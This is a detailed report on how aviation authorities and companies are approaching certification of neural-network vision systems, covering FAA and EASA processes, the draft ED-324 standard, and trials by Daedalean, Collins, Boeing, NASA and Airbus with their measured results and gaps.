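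When existing rules don't settle a question, the FAA and the applicant resolve it in an issue paper, which records the problem and the agreed way to show compliance. The applicant gets an answer for its own product without waiting for a general rule, but another company with a different neural network may have to repeat the process.

At meetings with industry, the FAA has since described the properties of a trained model that it wants applicants to turn into requirements. One is how closely the output matches the expected output in the data. The FAA calls this "precision", which is not the same as a detector's precision. Other properties include the expected error and the statistical confidence in it, how much the output changes when the input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs. The FAA also wants to know what the model does outside its ODD.

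These properties are harder to establish for images than for numbers. An engineer can check whether the data cover every airspeed from 100 to 300 knots, but has no similar scale for checking whether images cover every possible truck. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June 2026 on work that ended in 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such applications with confidence.

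### The Collins cruise-level adviser

The clearest example of an agreed method comes from Recommended Cruise Level, a Collins Aerospace function that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilots. It uses a compact neural network in place of an algorithm that needs much more computing power. Collins and the FAA deliberately chose a DAL D function that leaves the pilot to decide whether to follow the advice.

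Collins began with a white paper that described the network and its ODD, the training data and procedure, and test results for accuracy and reliability. After the FAA reviewed it, the FAA and Collins agreed on a method of compliance and recorded it in an issue paper. The method applies to several technical standard orders, which are the FAA's minimum standards for particular kinds of equipment. The network had to meet the same safety requirements as conventional software performing the same function.

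Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works at Collins, conclude that novel machine-learning algorithms can be certified under existing processes. They describe an agreement on what to show, which is an important step but falls short of product approval.

The cruise-level network is easier to check than a camera system because the algorithm it replaces can calculate the right answer for any input, so developers can produce as much correctly labelled data as they like. Its low DAL has little to do with this. The inputs are also presumably a few numbers with known limits, such as weight and temperature. Five inputs with 20 steps each give 3.2 million combinations, which a computer could check in under an hour at 1,000 a second. Developers of an obstacle detector can't generate labels or check input combinations this way. The crew also has plenty of time to reject a poor altitude suggestion.

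The example shows how an applicant and the FAA can reach an agreement but gives little guidance on proving that a detector finds people at dusk.

### ED-324/ARP6983, the standard both sides are waiting for

A joint committee of EUROCAE and SAE International has been working since 2019 on a standard for machine learning in aviation, to be numbered ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. If EASA and the FAA accept it, companies could follow one process for both agencies, as they do with DO-178C.

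The committee has not published ED-324. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page listed it as a draft in October 2026, with a target date of 31 December. The first SAE ballot closed in April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) then invited comments from August to mid-September. At that time the committee was aiming for June 2026. A companion document with examples has been delayed further, from the second quarter of 2026 to June 2027, so the first users may have the standard for months without worked examples.

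The draft uses the W-shaped process and EASA's idea of a machine learning constituent, and sets objectives for the data, training, verification and implementation. Its first issue covers only networks that learn from labelled data before entering service. Applicants still have to analyse the hazards first, and they can use the standard only if the result is DAL C or lower. The first issue also excludes security and human factors.

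The presentation by SAE International and EUROCAE treats a deployed model as ordinary software, which is qualified if it is correct and not otherwise. A detector that makes errors on some images can still be correct, because the requirement can include an error rate. If the requirement allows the detector to miss 10% of encounters, a detector that misses 8% is correct. The safety assurance then depends on whether 10% was the right limit and whether the test measured the miss rate properly.

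EASA worries mainly about the timing of the draft standard, which it needs for its rulemaking under the AI Act. The FAA objects that the draft focuses on the development process instead of on evaluating the finished model.

For a detector, evidence about the development process and evidence from testing make up for each other's weaknesses. A team could follow a good process and still produce a network that overlooks people in dark clothes, which only a test of the finished network would reveal. But the test can cover only the obstacles someone included, so a reviewer also needs to know how the developers chose their data. As the required miss rate falls, tests can provide less of the evidence. Thirty staged encounters can support a claim at DAL C, but nobody can run enough tests for DAL A, where most of the evidence would have to come from the development process.

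### Objections from industry and pilots

Companies mainly worry about paying for approval twice. Bezzecchi and colleagues, all from industry, warn that separate approvals in Europe and the United States could make machine learning too expensive for aviation. They recommend joint trial projects and want each authority to accept the other's findings under the existing EU–US safety agreement. EASA and the FAA have publicly promised to make full use of that agreement, but the promise does not replace a shared standard. Neogi (2025), writing for NASA in *Developing AI/ML Components (and their Standards) for Civil Aviation*, says the lack of suitable assurance methods also makes development uneconomical and delays adoption.

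The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that humans must remain the only decision-makers. It warned against rules that might give AI even limited operational authority in safety-critical situations. It considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or track how they reach their decisions. It also fears that an AI system might stop giving answers, or give fabricated ones, at the edge of its ODD without alerting the crew.

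In the same article, EASA points to the limits it has set: low criticality at first, no learning in operation, and enough explanation for operators to know a system's limitations and intervene safely. This answers part of the objection. A detector that marks trucks on a display leaves every decision to the pilots, but one that brakes by itself at level 2A has some operational authority, even if the pilots can override it. A literal reading of the demand for understandable decisions would also exclude every deep detector, even one that only gives warnings. EASA instead accepts incomplete understanding if other evidence and safety measures limit the risk.

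The failures in Klushyn and colleagues' foggy landing showed that the concern about the edge of the ODD is well founded. EASA also told the September conference that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough and that the human role must be realistic in abnormal situations.

Aviation professionals other than pilots also have doubts about AI. Agence Europe's *EASA identifies several concerns among aviation professionals regarding introduction of AI* reports that about two-thirds of respondents to an EASA survey rejected at least one proposed use of AI.

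### Monitoring in service and approving a new version

EASA proposes that organisations define measurable performance indicators, detect deviations from them and keep records that investigators can follow. For an obstacle detector, the false-alarm rate is a convenient indicator because crews notice false alarms. A fleet that flies 300,000 hours a year with 0.3 false alarms an hour would have 90,000 false alarms a year, so even a 5% increase would soon be detectable.

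Misses are much harder to monitor. Suppose the detector misses 10% of this fleet's 30 encounters a year, or three on average. If new vehicles or repainted markings doubled the miss rate, the average would rise to six. But even at the original rate, chance would produce six or more misses in about one year in 12. The operator also has to discover the misses, since they trigger no alert.

Ordinary traffic could provide a faster indicator of a fall in recall at one airport. Aircraft and many vehicles near the taxiway broadcast their positions, so an operator could compare the detector's output with those broadcasts and get thousands of results a day. This method can't measure recall for people, animals or debris, and it depends on keeping detailed recordings. The European Cockpit Association wants such data protected from commercial and punitive use, and wants pilots to give collective consent.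 A monitoring programme that records how crews taxi therefore needs their agreement as well as EASA's.

If monitoring reveals a problem, EASA requires developers to retrain the network on the ground, rather than let it learn from images on board, and to introduce the new version through a controlled and documented change. Under the W-shaped process, they would have to check the new data, train and test the model, convert it again and repeat the system tests that the change could affect. The camera, the display and most conventional software may stay the same.

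Correcting one fault can cause new errors elsewhere, as Fremont and colleagues found with TaxiNet. A developer therefore needs to repeat the whole test after each correction, including the conditions in which the old version did well.

A test set also becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose a developer needs a miss rate below 1 in 1,000 and tests each version on the same 3,000 encounters. A version exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing without a miss. If the developer tries 20 such versions and their results are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes by luck. Results from similar networks would be less independent, but the developer still needs new encounters for the final test. Each retraining can therefore require more staged or recorded encounters, which makes frequent updates expensive even when the network changes little.

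## What the first certification exercises showed

Since 2019, companies and authorities have tried out parts of the approval process on several vision systems, mainly to learn what the rules should require. Only some of the projects included flights, and fewer published error rates.

### EASA's studies with Daedalean

EASA's first project was with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops autonomous flight software. From July 2019 to March 2020, they studied how an applicant could assure a neural network that guides a landing aircraft. The W-shaped process comes from the resulting report, which EASA called a first major step in defining learning assurance. The study covered generalisation and how to include a network in a safety assessment, but left the hardware and software that run the network on the aircraft to a second project.

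That project ran from July 2020 to May 2021 and used traffic detection as its example. EASA and Daedalean reissued the report in January 2024 with an appendix on graphics processors. The system Cima and colleagues describe supplements an aircraft's existing traffic equipment, which detects only aircraft carrying compatible devices. One version informs the pilot, and another sends its output to the flight computer of a fully autonomous aircraft. Both versions work only in good visibility, at least 300 feet above the ground, and between an hour after sunrise and an hour before sunset.

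The network examines each image in tiles of 512 by 512 pixels, or 54 tiles for a 12-megapixel image if they don't overlap. For each box, it gives a score to every type of aircraft and to "no object". Cima and colleagues let the designer of the system that receives these scores decide what counts as a detection. A traffic warning could use only the "no object" score, so that an aircraft whose score is split between two types still counts. The pilot also gets a small picture of each detected aircraft, which helps them spot the aircraft and recognise false alarms.

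The second study's conclusions concern methods, such as how to move a trained network to a flight computer without losing performance and how to divide assurance levels between the network and the tracker. They do not include a measured miss rate for a finished product. EASA and the developer wrote the report together and removed confidential details from the public version. They state in a disclaimer that the work creates no expectation of later certification.

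### The landing system that the FAA flew with

The FAA and Daedalean continued work on the landing system between September 2020 and September 2021. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the design, the data and a day of test flights. The system guides a small aircraft from 3.7 kilometres to about 560 metres before the runway threshold. It needs a hard-surface runway, visibility of at least 4 kilometres and the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon.

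Balduzzi and colleagues consider two uses that differ greatly in criticality: displaying guidance to a pilot and steering an aircraft that has no pilot. The intended first product was "non-required safety enhancing equipment", an FAA category for devices that an aircraft can legally fly without.

The system uses two networks. An object detector draws a box around the runway in the full image. Software then enlarges the box to three times its size, crops the image to it and scales the result to 128 by 128 pixels. A second network describes the runway's outline with six numbers, including the vanishing point where the runway's edges would meet. Conventional software converts these numbers into the aircraft's position and attitude, and a filter smooths the results.

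Balduzzi and colleagues decided against using the four corners of the runway, which the later system from Stanford and Airbus uses. Trees can hide a corner, and a small error in locating one corner can cause a large error in height.

The second network is really four networks with the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Each one gives an estimate μₘ and a standard deviation σₘ. The system averages the estimates to get μ and calculates the combined uncertainty as

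σ² = average of σₘ² + average of (μₘ − μ)²

The second term measures how much the networks disagree. If three networks estimate a distance of 10 pixels and one estimates 14, each with a standard deviation of 1, the average is 11 and the second term is 3. The combined standard deviation is then 2, twice that of each network. If all four make the same mistake, the second term is zero and the error goes undetected. Balduzzi and colleagues say that developers must show that the networks don't fail in the same way. That will be difficult for four copies of one design trained on much the same images.

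### Data without a separate test set

Daedalean labelled over 200,000 real images for this network, which took more than 1,100 hours at about 20 seconds an image. Developers added 30,000 synthetic images and used about 85% of the total for training. They altered these training images to produce about 100 million samples, or roughly 500 versions of each.

They also translated the visual conditions into requirements that software can check. For example, brightness must be between 30 and 140, and contrast between 25 and 95.

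The validation sets contain about 2,000 images each and range from easy to hard. One consists of random frames, some taken a fraction of a second before or after a training image. Others contain whole approaches that the developers kept out of training, at airfields in Switzerland, the Czech Republic and Florida. The hardest set contains only runways absent from the training data.

The project did not include a separate test set. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this to cost and the early stage of the design, and they used other evidence instead. But they also explain that choosing between networks by their results on validation images is effectively training on those images. The project therefore tried out the W-shaped process without the measurement meant to give an unbiased result.

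### Flights to familiar and unfamiliar runways

On 31 March 2021, a pilot from the avionics company Avidyne flew a Cessna 182 with a camera under its right wing to airports on Florida's Atlantic coast, with FAA staff present. The two flights included 18 approaches in total, and each flight ended with a landing at Orlando Melbourne.

| Runway | Approaches in the training data | Test approaches | Result |
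|---|---|---|---|
| Sebastian 10 | 25 | 4 | Guidance on all four, with the runway lost for a few seconds in sharp turns |
| Vero Beach 12L | None | 4 | Guidance on two, none on the other two |
| Vero Beach 12R | None | 3 | Guidance on all three, despite severe glare |
| Sebastian 23 | 2 | 7 | Guidance from 2.6 km at first, and from shorter distances as the light faded |
| Orlando Melbourne 9L | 4 | 2 final landings | Good guidance by day, none in low light |

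On the two unfamiliar runways, the system gave guidance on five of seven approaches. The approaches were not independent, because both runways are at the same airport. Even if they had been, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate would run from about 4% to 71%. The flights show that the network can work on an unfamiliar runway, but not how often it will. Future Transport News' *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, which Daedalean wrote, reports that the system performed well and spotted a runway it had not been trained on from almost 5 kilometres away, but doesn't mention the two approaches without guidance.

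Both failures happened because a parallel runway entered the camera's view first. The system's uncertainty was very high, so it gave no guidance. For a pilot who can see the runway, no guidance is much safer than guidance to the wrong runway. Between airports, however, the system briefly tracked a river with two bridges as a runway.

An error in the runway database also affected the results. The system needs the runway's width because a single camera can't distinguish a narrow runway nearby from a wide one further away. At Vero Beach, the database width was slightly wrong, so the system underestimated both its distance and its height. If the database gives 29 metres for a runway that is 30 metres wide, an aircraft 1,500 metres away and 80 metres up appears to be 1,450 metres away and 77 metres up. The approach angle stays the same because both estimates shrink by the same proportion.

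Balduzzi and colleagues argue that if the database is correct and the outline on the display matches the runway, the calculated position must be right. A pilot could catch large errors this way, but not a wrong runway width or an error too small to see on the screen.

The tests measured accuracy against ordinary GPS, with an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres. On the first approach, the system mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the GPS track. The angle is measured from a point one kilometre beyond the threshold, so a GPS error of 10 metres alone amounts to almost 0.4 degrees where guidance ends. Measuring the system's accuracy there would require a more precise reference.

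FAA pilots noted that in the evening the system failed to detect a runway they could see. The camera had a fixed aperture and an exposure limit of 5 milliseconds, so its images were darker than the pilots' view. Some evening approaches took place during or after sunset, outside the operating limits, but the system still gave useful guidance on several of them. This is a good sign for the network, but the out-of-distribution monitor was unfinished and switched off, so the flights did not test whether the system would detect that it was outside its limits.

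The aircraft's computer could run the runway detector only once every 1.4 seconds, which explains the short losses in sharp turns. Faster hardware should reduce these losses. The flown version differed in other ways from the one in the safety analysis, so the flight results don't directly apply to a later product.

### A runway sign reader at DAL D

An applicant might not need new rules for a function that can do little harm. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, tested this idea with a hypothetical system that finds signs beside runways and taxiways. Its neural network draws boxes around the signs, and ordinary text-recognition software reads them.

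The design assurance level (DAL) the network needs depends on how it is used. If it only reads signs aloud to a pilot who can also see them, a failure has minor effects and DAL D is enough. If it warns the crew at a "no entry" sign and brakes when they don't react, Dmitriev and colleagues assign DAL C, since the pilot can override it. If it guides an aircraft without a pilot, it needs DAL B or A.

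The researchers worked through the 11 development and verification objectives that DO-178C sets at DAL D. They treated the training images as part of the requirements and had colleagues review them. They traced the tests to the requirements by sorting the test images into folders named after the requirements. They also tested the network in poor light and poor visibility, and on objects that carry text but aren't signs. DAL D doesn't require detailed low-level requirements or a measurement of code coverage, which are the objectives that suit a neural network least.

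Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all 11 necessary DAL D objectives. They excluded three from the study because conventional methods can handle them: the software architecture, loading the program onto the flight computer, and showing that it works there. They tested the network only on a PC.

Under the requirements Dmitriev and colleagues set, the network could meet its own requirement while the system fails. The system has to recognise signs up to 75 metres away and up to 20 degrees to either side, while the network only has to recognise signs at least 10 pixels high. If an image 128 pixels wide covers those 40 degrees, a sign one metre high is about 2 pixels high at 75 metres and reaches 10 pixels only at about 18 metres. DO-178C has an objective for comparing the two requirements, but Dmitriev and colleagues considered it met automatically because they used one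 set of requirements at both levels, so the check missed the conflict. The conflict matters only as an example, because they chose the numbers arbitrarily.

### What the 99% score covers

The final dataset has 500 synthetic images of four US airports from a flight simulator. Dmitriev and colleagues randomly assigned 55% to training, 15% to validation and 30% to testing, so the test images show the same airports as the training images. They added about 50 real frames from public videos of taxiing aircraft.

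The reported average precision on the synthetic and real test images together is above 99%, and the requirement was 95%. This number was calculated as recall, the share of actual signs that the network found, so false alarms on normal images don't lower it.

Fifty real images are too few to show that the network meets the requirement in operation. Even if it found the sign in all of them, its miss rate could be as high as 5.8%, at 95% confidence, while the requirement allows 5%. Dmitriev and colleagues also used failures on the test images to improve the training data and repeated the test until the network passed, so the final score overstates its performance. They describe the real-world test as a demonstration of the concept.

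### Getting from DAL D to DAL C

The automatic brake would need Design Assurance Level (DAL) C, where low-level requirements and code coverage become mandatory. Dmitriev and colleagues had proposed several substitutes but were still evaluating them.

Their main architectural option uses two dissimilar components, each developed to DAL D. The argument is that one development error should then not be enough to cause the failure. It depends on how the system combines the two answers. Suppose each network misses 5% of "no entry" signs and falsely reports one in 1% of the places without one, and their errors are independent:

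| The aircraft brakes if | Missed signs | Needless braking |
|---|---|---|
| Either network reports a sign | 0.25% | 2% |
| Both networks report a sign | 9.75% | 0.01% |

Two networks can reduce misses or false alarms in this way, but not both. Networks with different designs could still share weaknesses if they were trained on images from the same flight simulator, so a developer would need to train them on separate data too.

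Dmitriev and colleagues suggest replacing code coverage with a measure of how much of each neuron's range the tests have used. They say this measure needs further analysis before anyone can match it to assurance levels. They also suggest simulated scenarios chosen by statistical sampling.

For unusual images, they propose a runtime monitor that records each neuron's normal range and rejects images that fall outside it. Dario and colleagues tested a similar method, feature boxes, on runway images, and it missed most of the errors caused by strong noise. The case for DAL C therefore depends on methods that still need their own evidence, while the case for DAL D mostly uses existing methods.

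### Automated taxiing amid simulated traffic

Boeing's work with EASA covers a more demanding function, which Boeing describes as taking an aircraft from the gate to the runway. The system's machine-learning part detects and classifies objects and markings, and a separate controller operates the nosewheel, thrust and brakes under the pilots' supervision. The project examines two ways of using the system and tests EASA's future requirements on them. Boeing's announcement gives neither an assurance level nor any results.

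The level will depend largely on whether the pilots can correct a mistake in time. An aircraft moving at 10 metres per second would travel 20 metres while the pilot took two seconds to react, then another 25 metres while braking at 2 metres per second squared. The pilot could stop in time after noticing a truck the system had missed 60 metres ahead, but not 40 metres ahead.

In 2025, Boeing tested automated taxiing with a single-engine Cessna Caravan at NASA's Ames Research Center in California. Engineers turned taxi instructions into digital messages and sent them to the aircraft. The crew accepted each message and then either steered by hand or switched on the automatic system. According to NASA, the aircraft followed the instructions to the runway without further input from the pilot.

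Boeing (2025) explains that the team digitally recreated normal airport activity because the test site was much emptier than a working airport. This is a good way to test whether the aircraft gets the right route and follows it. But a simulated truck doesn't appear in front of a real camera, so the simulation can't test whether the object detector would find a real truck. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing's demonstrations under the EASA project included experimental machine-learning systems for taxiing and runway safety.

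### A real vehicle on the runway

NASA and Boeing addressed obstacle detection more directly in March 2026, again at Ames (AirPro News, *NASA Tests Runway Safety And Flight Routing Tech With FAA*, 24 September 2026). During the taxi tests, the aircraft followed digital routes by itself while researchers monitored sensors designed to detect vehicles and other aircraft in its path. In another test, the same sensors flagged a vehicle on the runway while a Boeing aircraft was preparing to land.

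This was a real detection from an approaching aircraft, whereas the traffic in 2025 was simulated. NASA doesn't say what kinds of sensor the aircraft carried or whether a neural network processed their data, so the test can't be counted as evidence for deep-learning vision. NASA also doesn't report the number of attempts, the distances or the number of false alarms. If this was the only attempt, even a system that misses 95% of vehicles would have had a 5% chance of succeeding. NASA next plans to connect the sensors and the digital taxi system to a simulated air traffic control environment.

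### Airbus's trials

Airbus has worked on similar functions in its Autonomous Taxi, Takeoff and Landing project (ATTOL), which equipped an airliner with sensors, computers and actuators. Acubed's *How Wayfinder is Using Neural Networks for Vision-Based Autonomous Landing* describes how an Airbus team set out to use deep learning to find and approach a runway. The team chose a neural network because hand-written rules for recognising a runway failed too easily in varied surroundings. The goal is to land almost anywhere without navigation equipment at the airport. The foggy landing that Klushyn and colleagues analysed is more useful as safety evidence, because they published the system's failures.

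Airbus's US defence business has also tested obstacle detection on an H145 helicopter, which is meant to carry supplies for the US Marine Corps. Jamison reports in *Airbus, Shield AI, L3Harris, Parry Labs Complete Autonomous H145 Test* that, in a fourth round of flights in Texas, the helicopter assessed its landing zone, detected obstructions and diverted to other sites. Jamison names no sensor types and gives no miss rate, so the account shows that the function worked in a trial but not how reliable it is.

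### The exercises side by side

| Exercise | Function | Criticality considered | Evidence | Main result | Still unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA–Daedalean, 2020 | Landing guidance | Safety-critical use in general | Design study | W-shaped process | Performance on the flight computer |
| EASA–Daedalean, 2021 | Traffic detection | Pilot advice and full autonomy | Design study | Methods for implementation and safety assessment | Miss rate of a finished system |
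| FAA–Daedalean, 2021 | Landing guidance | Pilot advice and full autonomy | Over 200,000 real images; 18 approaches and two final landings | Guidance on 5 of 7 approaches to unfamiliar runways | Failure rate at new airports; monitoring in flight |
| Runway sign reader | Finding signs | DAL D, with options for DAL C | 500 synthetic and about 50 real images | Over 99% of signs found | Real-world miss rate; the DAL C methods |
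| Boeing, 2025 | Automated taxiing | Pilots supervise | Caravan trials with simulated traffic | Aircraft followed digital routes | Detection of real obstacles |
| NASA–Boeing, 2026 | Runway and taxiway obstacles | Extra information for pilots | Field tests | Sensors flagged a vehicle on the runway | Miss and false-alarm rates; role of neural networks |
| Airbus ATTOL | Finding and approaching a runway | Autonomous landing | Airliner demonstrator | Runway recognition with deep learning | Failure rate in varied conditions |

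### Certification status

None of these exercises produced a certified product, and the published accounts contain no report of any authority certifying a camera-based deep-learning function, for any role or at any level. Balduzzi and colleagues state that theirs was not a full certification exercise, and the sign reader was hypothetical. The work NASA described in September 2026 was still research.

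By 2021, Daedalean was working with Honeywell and Avidyne to bring to market what it called the first machine-learning avionics. It described its camera system as "on a path to certification". In its 2020 roadmap, EASA did not expect to certify any machine-learning system before 2025, according to Dmitriev and colleagues.
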